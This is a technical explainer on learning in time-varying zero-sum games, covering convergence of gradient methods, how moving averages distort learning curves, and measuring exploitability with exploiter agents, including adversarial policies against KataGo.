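Changing payoffs can cause problems even if the equilibrium stays the same. For example, if the payoff is a·xy and a alternates between +1 and −1, the Even player wants to match in one round and mismatch in the next, but (0, 0) is the equilibrium of both games.

Write the pair of strategies as the complex number z = x + iy. A round of plain gradient play multiplies z by 1 − iηa, so two rounds multiply it by

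(1 − iη)(1 + iη) = 1 + η²,

which is 1.010 for η = 0.1. The second round undoes the first round's rotation but not its stretching.

Extragradient takes its real step from z using the slopes at the trial point (1 − iηa)z. The new pair is (1 − η²a² − iηa)z, and since a² = 1, two rounds multiply the distance by

(1 − η²)² + η² = 1 − η² + η⁴ ≈ 0.990.

The optimistic gradient counts the latest slope twice and subtracts the one before:

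zₜ₊₁ = zₜ − iη(2aₜzₜ − aₜ₋₁zₜ₋₁).

Suppose that every two rounds multiply the strategies by λ, so z₂ = λz₀ and z₃ = λz₁. Because aₜ₋₁ = −aₜ, a round with a = +1 followed by one with a = −1 gives

(λ + iη)z₀ = (1 − 2iη)z₁ and (λ − iη)z₁ = (1 + 2iη)λz₀.

Multiplying these equations together gives λ² − (1 + 4η²)λ + η² = 0. For η = 0.1, the roots are 1.030 and 0.010. At λ = 1 the left-hand side equals −3η², which is negative, so one root is above 1 at every step size.

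| Rule, with η = 0.1 | Factor over two rounds, fixed game | Factor over two rounds, alternating game | Rounds for a tenfold change, alternating game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.010 | 1.010 | 463, outward |
| Extragradient | 0.990 | 0.990 | 463, inward |
| Optimistic gradient | 0.990 | 1.030 | 154, outward |

Optimism fails because it corrects each step with last round's slope, which came from a different game. The old slope has the opposite sign, so subtracting it makes the step about three times as long as it should be instead of adding a small inward pull, and the players overshoot. Extragradient takes both of its slopes from the same round, so its inward pull is proportional to a² and doesn't depend on the sign of a.

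How often must the payoff change for this to matter? For small steps and any sequence of payoffs aₜ, the logarithm of the distance under the optimistic rule changes over time by about

(η²/2) × Σ[(aₜ − aₜ₋₁)² − aₜ₋₁²].

The players therefore approach equilibrium if the squared changes in the payoff a add up to less than the squared payoffs. If a switches between +1 and −1 and keeps each sign for k rounds, they approach it when k is above 4. If a follows a sine wave, the period has to be longer than six rounds. A daily pattern spread over thousands of rounds would not stop the players from approaching equilibrium in this game.

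### What the theorems cover

*On the Last-iterate Convergence in Time-varying Zero-sum Games* (Feng, Fu and colleagues, 2023) proves that extragradient converges exponentially fast in any periodic zero-sum game where strategies can be any real numbers, if the payoff tables share an equilibrium and the step is small enough for the largest table. It also proves that the optimistic gradient and negative momentum diverge exponentially in a game equivalent to a·xy, whatever step sizes and momentum the players choose.

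The proof for extragradient relies on its update matrix being "normal", which means the matrix never stretches a vector by more than the size of its largest eigenvalue. If no payoff table's update increases the distance from equilibrium, no sequence of these updates can. The optimistic update also depends on the previous round, and its matrix isn't normal. Under this update, either of the two alternating games would bring the players closer to equilibrium on its own, but alternating between them drives the players away.

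The methods differ less when the payoffs approach fixed values over time. Feng and colleagues write the payoff table in round t as A + Bₜ, where A is fixed and Bₜ shrinks to zero. All three methods converge to the equilibrium of A if the sizes of the Bₜ add up to a finite number, as they do when Bₜ shrinks at least as fast as 1/tᵖ for some p > 1. Extragradient converges even without that condition, but it is unknown whether the other two methods do.

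The 2023 results did not constrain strategies to be valid probabilities. In *Last-iterate Convergence Separation between Extra-gradient and Optimism in Constrained Periodic Games*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2024) found the same separation for multiplicative weights. In sign-switching matching pennies with small steps, the optimistic version moves to the boundary from every starting point except the equilibrium. Near the boundary, the two-round update has a curve of fixed points, none of which is an equilibrium. The extragradient version converges whenever the payoff tables share a unique, fully mixed equilibrium and the step is small enough.

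The 2024 paper also reports experiments in which the payoff tables had no common equilibrium. One game rotated through rock-paper-scissors, its reverse and a third table with a different equilibrium. The extragradient version ended in a cycle that repeated every three rounds, while the optimistic version again went to the boundary. A cycle with the same period as the game may therefore be the counterpart of convergence when the equilibrium keeps changing. Feng and colleagues have not proved that such a cycle always emerges.

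### Extragradient needs two looks at the same game

Two independent agents may be unable to use this advantage, because extragradient needs two gradient evaluations per iteration (*Convergence of log(1/ε) for Gradient-Based Algorithms in Zero-Sum Games*, 2024). *On the Convergence of No-Regret Learning Dynamics in Time-Varying Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2023) treats such two-point feedback as a stronger model than ordinary online learning, since each player also sees what an auxiliary pair of strategies would have earned.

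If the agents can observe the game only once per round, they have to make the trial step in one round and the real update in the next. In the alternating game, the trial step then uses the wrong sign. Every two rounds, the pair (x, y), treated as a complex number, is multiplied by 1 + η² + iη. For η = 0.1, this increases its distance from the equilibrium by a factor of 1.015, so this version diverges too.

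Agents that know the period can also keep the optimistic rule but predict each slope from the same point in the previous cycle, which here is two rounds ago. This brings the factor back to about 0.990 with only one look per round.

### Recurrence when payoffs repeat

The recurrence found in fixed zero-sum games can persist when the payoffs change over time. Fiez, Sim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* that continuous gradient play and the regularised-leader rules remain recurrent if the payoffs are periodic and the equilibrium stays fixed and, in games where strategies are probabilities, is fully mixed. The dynamics still preserve volume and keep the same energy constant, because neither property depends on the payoffs at a particular moment. The proof uses the strategies at one point in each period, since a fixed map takes them from one period to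 the next.

Periodic payoffs and a fixed equilibrium both matter. If the payoff is xy/t², the equilibrium stays at (0, 0) but the payoffs don't repeat. From time 2 onwards, the players turn a total of only half a radian around the equilibrium and converge to a point that isn't an equilibrium. In a simulation with periodic payoffs but a moving equilibrium, the players didn't return to their starting point either.

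The average strategies can also fail to converge to the equilibrium, which doesn't happen in a fixed game. Fiez and colleagues use a payoff a·xy with a = −1 for a time π, then +1 for π/2, then −1 for 3π/2. Players who start at (1, 0) go half a turn anticlockwise, come back a quarter turn, and then complete the circle. They pass through one quarter of the circle three times and the rest once, so their average strategies are about (−0.21, 0.21) instead of the equilibrium (0, 0), however many periods they play.

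Their average payoff over each period is still exactly zero, which is the value of the game. Fiez and colleagues prove more generally that when two players use regularised-leader rules in such games, their average payoffs converge to the average of the games' values over a period, even if their average strategies don't converge to the equilibrium.

### Measuring play without a fixed equilibrium

Ordinary regret compares an agent with a single strategy that may suit none of the games it faced, so theorists also use several other measures. In the table, uₜ is Even's expected payoff in round t, vₜ is the value of that round's game, and stars mark that game's equilibrium strategies.

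| Measure | Definition over T rounds |
|---|---|
| Dynamic regret (for Even) | Σ [uₜ(xₜ′, yₜ) − uₜ(xₜ, yₜ)], where the comparison strategy xₜ′ may change every round |
| Cumulative duality gap | Σ [max over x of uₜ(x, yₜ) − min over y of uₜ(xₜ, y)] |
| Regret against the moving value | the absolute value of Σ uₜ(xₜ, yₜ) − Σ vₜ |
| Forgetting-factor regret | Σ ρ^(T−t) [uₜ(xₜ*, yₜ) − uₜ(xₜ, yₜ*)], with ρ between 0 and 1 |

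If the comparison strategies are best responses, the two players' dynamic regrets add up to the cumulative duality gap.

*No-Regret Learning in Time-Varying Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced regret against the moving value. It replaces an older measure that compared total payoffs with the value of the summed payoff tables. In the paper's example, two players play matching pennies for T/2 rounds, then spend another T/2 rounds on a game in which one of them can win a point every time with the same action. Perfect play transfers T/2 points to that player, but the summed table has value zero, so the older measure gives perfect play a regret of T/2.

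The replacement can still fail to detect poor play because, as in a fixed game, payoffs can equal the game's value even when the strategies are far from equilibrium. The average duality gap can also be small despite occasional bad rounds. If the gap is 1 in rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and 0 in all others, its average over the first million rounds is 0.000019.

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting-Factor Regret for Online Zero-Sum Games*, show that regret that weights all rounds equally can stay low even when a player tracks a changing equilibrium poorly. In their example, the minimising player's equilibrium strategy is 1 for the first half of a T-round run and −1 for the second. A player who solves the game formed by all past payoffs has regret that grows only as log T. But that player's strategy in round t of the second half is T/t − 1, so it finishes at 0, halfway between the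 old equilibrium and the new one. With T = 100, it would come within 0.1 of −1 only in round 1,000, if play continued that long under the new equilibrium.

The forgetting factor makes such a failure visible. Suppose a pair plays perfectly for 9,900 rounds, the game changes, and each of the next 100 rounds has a gap of 1. The uniform average is 0.01, which looks like near-perfect play. With ρ = 0.95 and weights scaled to sum to one, the weighted average is 0.99.

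As Liu and colleagues define it, though, the measure doesn't work for matching pennies. Every strategy earns the value of the game against a fully mixed equilibrium strategy, so the bracket in the definition is zero whatever the players do. Replacing the equilibrium strategies with best responses fixes this by turning the measure into the ordinary duality gap. Liu and colleagues' theorems assume strongly convex-concave payoffs, for which small regret does imply that the players are close to equilibrium. Under that assumption, gradient play tracks the equilibrium ever more closely if the equilibrium's movement per round shrinks to zero.

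Neural networks generally don't have convex payoffs, and finding even one best response may be impractical. *A Stationarity-Based Regret Framework for Time-Varying Nonconvex Composite Optimization* (2026) instead measures how far each player is from a point where no small change would help. A low score implies that a player's strategies were approximately locally optimal against those its opponents actually used, but a large change of strategy might still improve its payoff.

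### What limited variation guarantees

No learner can do well if the game changes arbitrarily, so the guarantees depend on how much it changes in total. Zhang and colleagues measure this change with P, the total distance the equilibrium moves; V, the sum of the squared changes in the payoff table from one round to the next; and W, the total distance of the tables from their average. All three are zero in a fixed game and at most proportional to the number of rounds, T.

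Their method runs several learners with different step sizes for each player, plus one for each action that always plays that action. A further learner decides how much weight to give each of them. The players need full-information feedback but don't need to know P, V or W. Ignoring logarithms, each player's ordinary regret is at most of order √T against any opponent. If both use the method, regret against the moving value is at most of order

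min{√((1 + V)(1 + P)) + P, 1 + W},

and the average duality gap goes to zero if V and at least one of P and W grow more slowly than T.

Anagnostides and colleagues prove a stronger bound on the average gap for the plain optimistic gradient with a constant step:

√((1 + P′ + V)/T),

up to a constant. P′ is like P but allows approximate equilibria, with a charge for the error. This matters when two actions earn almost the same and the better one keeps changing. The exact equilibrium may then jump in every round, although either action would be nearly optimal throughout.

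Suppose the game jumps 100 times in a million rounds and is otherwise fixed. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the average gap is about 0.1 for Zhang and colleagues' method and 0.01 for the optimistic gradient. In the alternating game, V is about 4T, so neither bound is useful. This is consistent with the optimistic gradient diverging there.

Meng, Lei and Liu (2025), in *A Modular Algorithm for Non-Stationary Online Convex-Concave Optimization*, compare both players with any chosen sequence of strategies. If that sequence moves a total distance P over T rounds, their bound on the total gap is of order √((1 + P)T), up to logarithms, and they prove that no method can do better in the worst case. Equilibrium strategies may move little, but in matching pennies the gap against them does not measure how well the players are playing. If the comparison uses best responses instead,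 these can switch between heads and tails so often that P is proportional to T.

The algorithm can also use several predictors of the next payoffs, and its total gap stays nearly constant if one of them is always right. In the alternating game, a predictor that repeats the payoffs from two rounds ago is always right. But the algorithm chooses both players' strategies together by solving the predicted game, so the players are no longer independent learners.

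Prediction doesn't help when the changes are random. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) constructs a security game in which the attack intensity in each round is equally likely to be either of two levels, independently of past rounds. The defender's expected payoff is at most 1/4 per round under any learning rule, whatever the defender observes after each round, and a suitable fixed strategy achieves this maximum.

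## What does a moving average of a learning curve show and hide?

Most people judge a training run by its learning curve, which plots an agent's payoff against the number of rounds or episodes played. The raw curve is jagged because individual outcomes depend partly on luck, so many plots show a moving average instead. When two agents learn against each other, averaging can hide a real cycle. It can also turn random variation into slow waves that look like one agent overtaking the other.

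### Two ways to average

A simple moving average gives equal weight to the last W payoffs. If r(t) is the payoff in round t, the average is

m(t) = [r(t) + r(t − 1) + … + r(t − W + 1)] / W.

This is a trailing window because it uses no rounds after t. The centred window in TU Delft's *Appendix on Moving Average (optional)* averages round t and the M rounds on each side, so W = 2M + 1. It has no delay, but it can't cover the last M rounds of a run, which readers usually care about most.

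An exponential moving average updates a single number in every round:

m(t) = βm(t − 1) + (1 − β)r(t),

where β lies between 0 and 1. The payoff from k rounds ago has weight (1 − β)βᵏ, so old rounds fade gradually instead of dropping out. If the average starts at the first payoff, that payoff keeps a large weight for some time. With β = 0.99 it still has 37% of the weight after 100 rounds.

Both averages reduce noise. If each payoff contains independent noise with variance σ², the simple average has noise variance σ²/W and the exponential one has σ²(1 − β)/(1 + β). These are equal when β = (W − 1)/(W + 1), so a window of 100 rounds corresponds to β ≈ 0.98. According to *The Scientist and Engineer's Guide to Digital Signal Processing*, no filter is better than the simple average at removing random noise while keeping a sudden step sharp. But the book's chapter *Moving Average Filters* calls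 it the worst filter for separating one band of frequencies from another, and finding a cycle in a learning curve is that kind of task.

### How much of a cycle survives

Suppose the payoff contains a steady cycle with a period of P rounds. Write the cycle as e^(iωt) with ω = 2π/P. A trailing average multiplies it by a geometric series:

(1/W)[1 + e^(−iω) + … + e^(−iω(W−1))] = e^(−iω(W−1)/2) × sin(ωW/2) / (W sin(ω/2)).

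The first factor on the right is a delay of (W − 1)/2 rounds, as DSPRelated's *Running Sum Lowpass Filter* explains. The size of the second factor is the gain, the fraction of the cycle's height that survives:

gain = |sin(πW/P)| / (W sin(π/P)).

For the exponential average, the same calculation gives

gain = (1 − β) / √(1 − 2β cos(2π/P) + β²).

As shown earlier, gradient learners with a step size of 0.1 in matching pennies produce a payoff cycle of about 31.5 rounds. The table shows what share of this cycle remains after smoothing. Each β removes as much noise as the window beside it.

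| Window W | Cycle left by simple average | Matching β | Cycle left by exponential average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 0.82 | 71% |
| 32 | 1.5% | 0.94 | 30% |
| 50 | 19% | 0.96 | 20% |
| 63 | under 0.1% | 0.97 | 16% |
| 100 | 5% | 0.98 | 10% |

A window exactly one, two or three periods long removes the cycle completely, because the highs and lows within it cancel. This is why a 63-round window erases the cycle while a 50-round window leaves a fifth of it. These figures assume swings of constant height. In the gradient example, the swings grow by 1% per round, so the highs and lows no longer cancel exactly, and simple averages over 32 and 63 rounds each leave roughly 4% of the cycle. The other figures for the simple average fall slightly, for instance from 84% to 81% for ten rounds.

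When the window is between one and two periods long, the sine in the formula is negative, so the average turns the cycle upside down. With a centred window of 51 rounds, the plotted payoff peaks when the real payoff is at its lowest. The exponential average never inverts a cycle or removes it completely.

A long window may also make a cycle harder to see than it was in the raw data. A 100-round window divides the noise by ten but divides this cycle by about 19, so the cycle is only half as visible against the noise. The best simple window for seeing the cycle is about 0.37 times the period, here 12 rounds, which makes the cycle 2.7 times clearer than in the raw data. Someone who doesn't know the period in advance has to try several windows.

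### Why a flat average proves little

Suppose two players in matching pennies circle the equilibrium at a distance of 0.8. The payoff to Even swings between −0.32 and +0.32, and its average over each half turn is exactly zero, the value of the game. A 100-round average therefore stays within 0.02 of zero and looks flat, even though the duality gap never falls below 0.8.

The average can look just as flat while play gets worse. When gradient players with a step of 0.1 spiral outwards from distance 0.1 to distance 1 over 463 rounds, the gap grows about tenfold, but the 100-round average of Even's expected payoff stays within about 0.02 of zero.

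Plotting averaged strategies instead of payoffs can still hide cycling, because average strategies can converge while play keeps circling. *Evolutionary Game Theory Squared* (2020) describes a line of research that relies on this. A plot of Even's average probability of heads would settle at 1/2 and hide the circling. But a moving average doesn't always look flat when players cycle, since in Shapley's game even the average over all past rounds never settles.

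The duality gap is safer to average because it can't be negative, so good rounds and bad rounds don't cancel. For the players at distance 0.8, its average is about 1.02, which correctly shows they are far from equilibrium. As before, the gap is hard to compute in a large game.

Averaging over training runs can flatten cycles, as averaging over time does. If 30 runs contain the same cycle but each is at a random point in it, their mean typically retains about 1/√30, or 18%, of the cycle's height. A plot of the mean can therefore look smooth even though every run oscillates.

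### Misdated turning points

In a zero-sum game with value zero, one agent overtakes the other when its payoff rises above zero. If Even's payoff rises steadily and crosses zero in round 1,000, a trailing 100-round average crosses zero about 50 rounds later. An exponential average with β = 0.98 lags by β/(1 − β) = 49 rounds.

When the payoff jumps, the delay depends on the size of the jump. Suppose Even finds a new tactic and its payoff jumps from −0.8 to 0.2. Both averages then take 80 rounds to cross zero, because the new wins must offset larger old losses. If the payoff rises to only 0.01, the simple average takes 99 rounds and the exponential one 218. The simple average always crosses within W rounds of a lasting change, but the exponential average can take any number of rounds.

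The exponential average also delays slow changes more than fast ones. With β = 0.98, it shifts a slow trend by 49 rounds but a 31-round cycle by only 7, so events that happened together can appear at different times on the same plot.

Smoothing two agents' curves differently can make one agent appear to be ahead of the other. Suppose two agents in a game that isn't zero-sum have equal returns, both rising by 0.01 per round. If one curve uses a 10-round window and the other a 100-round window, the second curve lags by 45 more rounds and appears 0.45 lower. This can happen by accident when a training program logs the agents at different intervals and the plot averages over a fixed number of logged points.

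### Slow waves from pure luck

Now suppose both players are exactly at the equilibrium of matching pennies and stay there. Each round is an independent coin flip worth +1 or −1, so there is nothing to see. The 100-round average has a standard deviation of 0.1, but it changes slowly, since two averages that are k rounds apart share W − k of their payoffs. Their correlation is

1 − k/W for k up to W, and zero beyond that.

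Neighbouring points therefore have a correlation of 0.99, and points 50 rounds apart have a correlation of 0.5. If the noise is normally distributed, the raw series changes sign every 2 rounds on average, and the 100-round moving average does so every 22 rounds. The sign changes also come in clusters, separated by longer stretches in which one player seems to be winning. A reader could easily mistake this pattern for Even taking the lead, Odd adapting and Even responding.

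Statisticians have known since 1927 that averaging can produce irregular swings from data that had none, a result Weisstein describes in *Slutzky-Yule Effect*. As Pollock (2014) recounts in *Cycles, Syllogisms and Semantics*, Eugen Slutsky applied a moving average to random numbers from a public lottery and obtained a series that looked like a business cycle. In the same year, Udny Yule fed random shocks into an equation in which each value depends on the previous two, and the output had cycles so regular that one might suspect a mechanical cause.

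Combining several filters can make the effect stronger. The economist Simon Kuznets took a five-year average of annual data and then computed its change over ten years. Pollock shows that this more than triples the variance of 20-year cycles, and reports that Howrey concluded in 1968 that the procedure had produced the long economic swings Kuznets described. Plotting how much a five-point average has improved over the last ten evaluations applies the same filter to a learning curve, and would amplify cycles of about 20 evaluations even in pure noise. According to notes from San José State University, smoothing an already smoothed temperature series also makes spurious cycles more likely. The same can happen to learning curves, because some training libraries report an average over recent episodes, which may be smoothed again when plotted.

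### Are filters to blame?

Pollock thinks economists blame filters for too much. Random noise already contains cycles of every length, and a filter can only strengthen or weaken them. He tolerates the usual wording for Slutsky's example but rejects it for the Hodrick–Prescott filter, a common method of removing trends from economic data, because the filter's gain never exceeds 1 and so it adds nothing. The simple moving average also has a gain of at most 1.

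This dispute is largely about words, and for learning curves it matters less than what the waves are evidence of. The average correctly shows that Even won more often in some stretches of 100 rounds than in others, but that doesn't mean that either player's strategy changed. Pollock himself doubts that a slow cycle extracted from noise of all frequencies means much. He thinks it means more when the raw data have a distinct component at that frequency, so he advises analysts to know both the filter's response and the frequencies in their data.

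He also identifies a real distortion he calls spurious regularity. Subtracting a flexible trend shrinks large, slow movements more than small, fast ones. The remaining fluctuations then have similar heights and cross the axis more often, so an uneven drift can resemble a steady cycle.

Removing a straight-line trend can mislead too. A random walk is a series that adds a new random step to its previous value, much as a policy accumulates noise over many updates. Nelson and Kang (1981), in *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series*, showed that subtracting a fitted line from a random walk leaves what looks like a cycle about 0.83 times as long as the sample, or 8,300 rounds in a run of 10,000. Pollock accepts the word "spurious" here, but notes that the comparison with a random walk starts to fail once the data contain more than two or three major cycles. One large rise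 and fall in a detrended learning curve is therefore weak evidence of cycling, but a dozen similar ones would be hard to explain as an effect of detrending a random walk.

### Autocorrelations of smoothed curves

People often look for cycles using an autocorrelation plot, which shows how strongly a series correlates with itself at each delay, or lag. McElroy (2012), in *The perils of inferring serial dependence from sample autocorrelations*, warns against trusting such plots for moving-average series. Estimated autocorrelations form smooth waves even at lags where the true value is zero, because the estimates at neighbouring lags are correlated with each other.

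McElroy simulated a series of 50 points, each the sum of four successive random numbers. Its true autocorrelation is zero from lag four onwards. Standard software draws a band of ±0.277 around zero, and several of the estimates at higher lags fell outside it. That band assumes unsmoothed noise. The correct band for this series is ±0.460, and all of those estimates fell within it.

For an average over W points, the band has to be wider by a factor of

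√(1 + (W − 1)(2W − 1)/(3W)).

This is 1.66 for four points, as in McElroy's example, and 8.2 for a 100-round window. In a run of 10,000 rounds, the software would draw a band of about ±0.02 instead of the correct ±0.16. Testing the raw series is simpler, and the next section explains how to do it.

### How researchers smooth in practice

Reinforcement learning papers often don't explain how they smooth their learning curves. *Open RL Benchmark* (Huang, Gallouédec et al., 2024) examined curves in a selection of influential papers and found only one that described its smoothing precisely. Two others mentioned smoothing but gave no method, and two more probably smoothed their curves without mentioning it. The papers also differed in whether they plotted returns from training or from separate evaluations, and in whether the shaded band around a curve showed a standard deviation, half a standard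 deviation, the full range or a confidence interval.

Readers usually can't undo the smoothing, because few papers publish the underlying data. The developers of Cleanba, a platform for distributed training, wanted to compare it with an older algorithm, IMPALA, but they had only smoothed curves from earlier studies, so they had to rerun the experiments. Huang and colleagues also warn that averaging over runs can hide unusual events and sudden breaks in learning. They have published the raw records of about 25,000 runs.

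Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, show how much a learning curve can miss. They trained single agents with PPO on seven simulated control tasks, with 30 random seeds each, and estimated the true performance of each policy produced during training from 500 separate episodes. Performance rose and fell throughout training. In the worst task, a two-legged walker, the gap between the best policy and the latest one was typically 44% of the gap between the best policy and the run's average.

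They then compared this record with an estimate that some libraries compute by averaging the 50 most recent training episodes. The estimate was generally smoother than the true curve and often rose too steadily. It showed some drops in performance as smaller or later than they were. Averaging only partly explains these errors, because the training episodes also included random exploration and had already been used to update the policy. An estimate from five fresh episodes per policy followed the true curve closely. Echevarrieta and colleagues caution that smoothing can hide the oscillations and peaks of individual policies, so the last policy may look like the best when an earlier one was better.

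These agents had no learning opponent. Therefore, neither an oscillating curve nor a smooth one proves whether the agents in a two-agent run are chasing each other.

### A case from cyber defence

In *Towards Attacker Type Agnostic Cyber Defense Agents*, Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2025) report a case where smoothing affected a plot of attackers and defenders. They trained both sides with PPO in a simulated computer network. A ransomware attacker tried to control at least 80% of the machines, and an advanced persistent threat (APT) tried to reach the data on one valuable machine. The defender received a reward of 5,000 for eliminating the attacker, minus penalties for its actions. One side's reward tended to fall when the other's rose, but the game was not zero-sum.

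In two of the four training set-ups, the program picked one of the two attackers at random for each of 3,500 training steps. The first used an ordinary defender, which met the APT attacker 1,701 times and the ransomware attacker 1,799 times. The second used a hierarchical defender that switched between two sub-policies. In the plots, the defender's rewards started high and fell towards zero as the attackers learned. Galinkin and colleagues point out that smoothing and random assignment together make the APT attacker's early returns look higher than they were.

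The plotted curve is a best-fit curve of order 5, not a moving average. If this means a fifth-degree polynomial, as it usually does, each point on the curve depends on the whole run, including rewards from thousands of steps later, and the curve has at most two peaks and two troughs, however often the rewards rose and fell. Galinkin and colleagues describe rewards as fairly stable from step 1,500 onwards for defenders that faced only one attacker type. The trend may have been stable, but the plotted curve couldn't have shown a fast cycle.

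Their main conclusions rest on separate evaluation games, which the smoothing doesn't affect. Defenders trained against both attackers did better on average than specialists but still lost most games. The hierarchical defender won 17.6% of games and the ordinary one won 17.25%. No defender won more than 4.6% of games against the APT attacker.

Even there, the ranking depended on the kind of average. The hierarchical defender had the best mean reward, 383. The ordinary defender had the best interquartile mean, which ignores the top and bottom quarters of the results, at −326 against −370. A few wins worth 5,000 raise the mean a great deal, but the interquartile mean leaves most of them out.

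### Averaging the agent instead of the plot

Smoothing a learning curve changes only the plot, while averaging an agent's parameters over time creates a different agent with its own behaviour and payoffs.

A smoothed reward curve can't predict how an agent with averaged parameters will perform, and only new games can measure it. Suppose a parameter jumps between +1 and −1 during training, and the reward is 0 when the parameter is within 0.5 of zero and −10 otherwise. The smoothed curve shows −10, but an agent with the averaged parameter, 0, earns a reward of 0. If the good values were near +1 and −1 instead, the smoothed curve would be high and the averaged agent would do badly.

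*The Unusual Effectiveness of Averaging in GAN Training* (Yazıcı, Foo and colleagues, 2018) studies parameter averaging in generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator tries to distinguish them from real ones. The training program keeps an average of the generator's parameters but doesn't use it in training, so the two networks keep cycling as before.

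Earlier work showed that, for the payoff xy in continuous time, a uniform average over all past parameters converges to the equilibrium, but Yazıcı and colleagues prove that an exponential average keeps circling it on a smaller orbit. In matching pennies with a step size of 0.1, where the strategies complete a cycle in about 63 rounds, an exponential average with β = 0.99 shrinks the orbit to about 10% of its original size, and β = 0.999 shrinks it to about 1%. The duality gap of the averaged pair shrinks by the same factor, so the averaged strategies are closer to equilibrium in this case.

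The result for xy doesn't guarantee that averaging helps neural networks, because averaging their parameters doesn't average their behaviour. But Yazıcı and colleagues found that both uniform and exponential averaging improved image quality on several datasets. Exponential averaging was usually more reliable, because a uniform average keeps including poor parameters from early in training. It also improved generators trained with optimistic and other stabilising methods, which they take as a sign that those methods were still cycling. They prove that, near an equilibrium, the exponential average is stable exactly when the original training is, so it can't stabilise a run that spirals away from the equilibrium.

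Block, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, found similar benefits for single agents that learn to imitate recorded expert behaviour. In a simulated walking task, an agent's reward changed sharply even between consecutive updates, although its imitation error hardly changed. Exponentially averaging the agent's parameters made its rewards much steadier. This held across all the tasks and network designs they tried, and averaging never reduced performance. These experiments had no opponent, so they don't show how an averaged agent would do against one that keeps adapting.

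### Rules for reporting a smoothed curve

1. Give the type of average, the window or β in rounds, and whether the window is trailing or centred. Include any averaging that the training library has already done.
2. Show the raw curve behind the smoothed one, plot at least some runs individually, and publish the data.
3. Use the gain formula to state which cycles the plot could show. Repeat the plot with a much shorter window, and with one that isn't a multiple of the first.
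4. Smooth both agents in the same way, and date turning points from the raw data or a short centred window.
5. Shuffle the raw payoffs, smooth them again and compare. If the shuffled curve has similar waves, the original waves are not evidence of a cycle.
6. Compute autocorrelations and significance tests before smoothing.
7. State whether the curve describes the agent in training or one with averaged parameters, and evaluate the averaged agent in games of its own.

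## Which measurements tell settling from cycling in a training run?

An agent's win rate against its current opponent is easy to log but is a poor measure of whether the pair is settling. Suppose two equally matched agents each gain 200 points a week on the Elo scale, a chess rating system in which a 200-point lead means winning about 76% of games. Each still wins half its games against the other, as it would if neither had learned anything. Two agents that circle the equilibrium of matching pennies at a distance of 0.8, as in an earlier example, also win half their games on average.

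A lasting change in the win rate is also ambiguous, since a rise to 60% may mean that one agent improved or that the other got worse. Researchers who evolve competing populations call this the Red Queen effect. To find out which agent changed, one can hold one side fixed while measuring the other, or look at the strategies themselves.

### The duality gap in small games

For a payoff table, computing the duality gap takes two matrix products, so a program can log it every round. In a card game with several moves, the program has to work through the whole game tree to compute it. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) reports that computing an exact best response takes 30 microseconds in Leduc poker, a very small poker game. The computation is barely feasible in two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points, and infeasible in the no-limit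 version, which has about 10¹⁶⁰.

The gap doesn't show whether the players are moving. It stays between 0.8 and 1.13 on the circle at distance 0.8, and it stays at 0.8 for a pair stuck at (0.8, 0). A gap that falls to zero and stays there rules out cycling away from equilibrium, but a persistent gap has several possible explanations. A common mistake is to measure strategies other than those of the agent in use, such as the running average or the version that still explores.

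### Exploiters in large games

In a large game, researchers can freeze one agent and train another, the exploiter, to beat it. The exploiter then faces a fixed environment, so ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning is enough. If the value of the game is v and the exploiter earns e, the frozen agent's share of the duality gap is at least e − v. The share may be larger, because it depends on the best possible response, which the exploiter may not have found. Bounding the whole gap requires a second exploiter trained against the other agent.

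The bound can be quite loose. Timbers and colleagues' neural-network exploiter found 86% of the exact figure against a player that acts at random in Leduc poker. In a reduced form of no-limit hold'em, their method found 99% against a random player but only 69% against one that always calls. A search method that other researchers had designed by hand for poker found 65% against the random player and 99% against the one that always calls. Running different kinds of exploiter and keeping the highest result can therefore tighten the bound.

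An exploiter may fail because it had nothing to learn from. Timbers and colleagues trained exploiters against their own copy of the chess program AlphaZero. The exploiters beat the version saved after 50,000 training steps but none saved after 100,000 or more. These later versions were not especially strong, and without search they lost to the chess program Stockfish at its lowest level. The researchers think the exploiter failed against them because it never won a game, so it got no signal about what to improve.

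A strong general player cannot replace an exploiter. A near-equilibrium strategy won only 30% of what could be won against a weak Leduc agent, because an equilibrium strategy protects its user but is not designed to target the opponent's mistakes.

Training an exploiter to find a best response takes a lot of computation. In Leduc poker, it took 150 seconds, five million times as long as computing the best response exactly. In chess and Go, it took 68 specialised chips running for a day. Exact exploitability would mean little in those games anyway, since a chess agent that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as one that always resigns. The amount of training an exploiter needs to beat each agent distinguishes them.

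In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained the best-known exploiters to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. With less than 14% of KataGo's training compute, the exploiters won over 97% of games, mostly by luring KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones that they then captured. Amateurs can beat these exploiters. KataGo learned by self-play, which converges to equilibrium in idealised versions, but its losses show that strong results against people and other programs were poor evidence that it had reached equilibrium.

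*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested several defences. KataGo's developer had added positions from the ring attack to its training, and the new version no longer lost to the original exploiter. After further training, which took 8% of the compute spent on the defence, that exploiter won 92% of games. Another exploiter won 56% against a version from May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. A version that replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, still lost 78% of games to a retrained exploiter.

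The closest evidence for independent learners comes from *FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024), which trained agents to play the video game *Street Fighter II*. The Elo ratings of independent PPO learners rose, then oscillated around their peak, while methods that train against a population of opponents kept improving. Exploiters still won between 88% and 100% of games against the best agents from every method. Among agents playing on the left side, the best population-trained agent was rated 1682 and the best independent learner 1082. A 600-point lead corresponds to a 97% win rate, yet exploiters beat the two agents 94% and 96% of the time.

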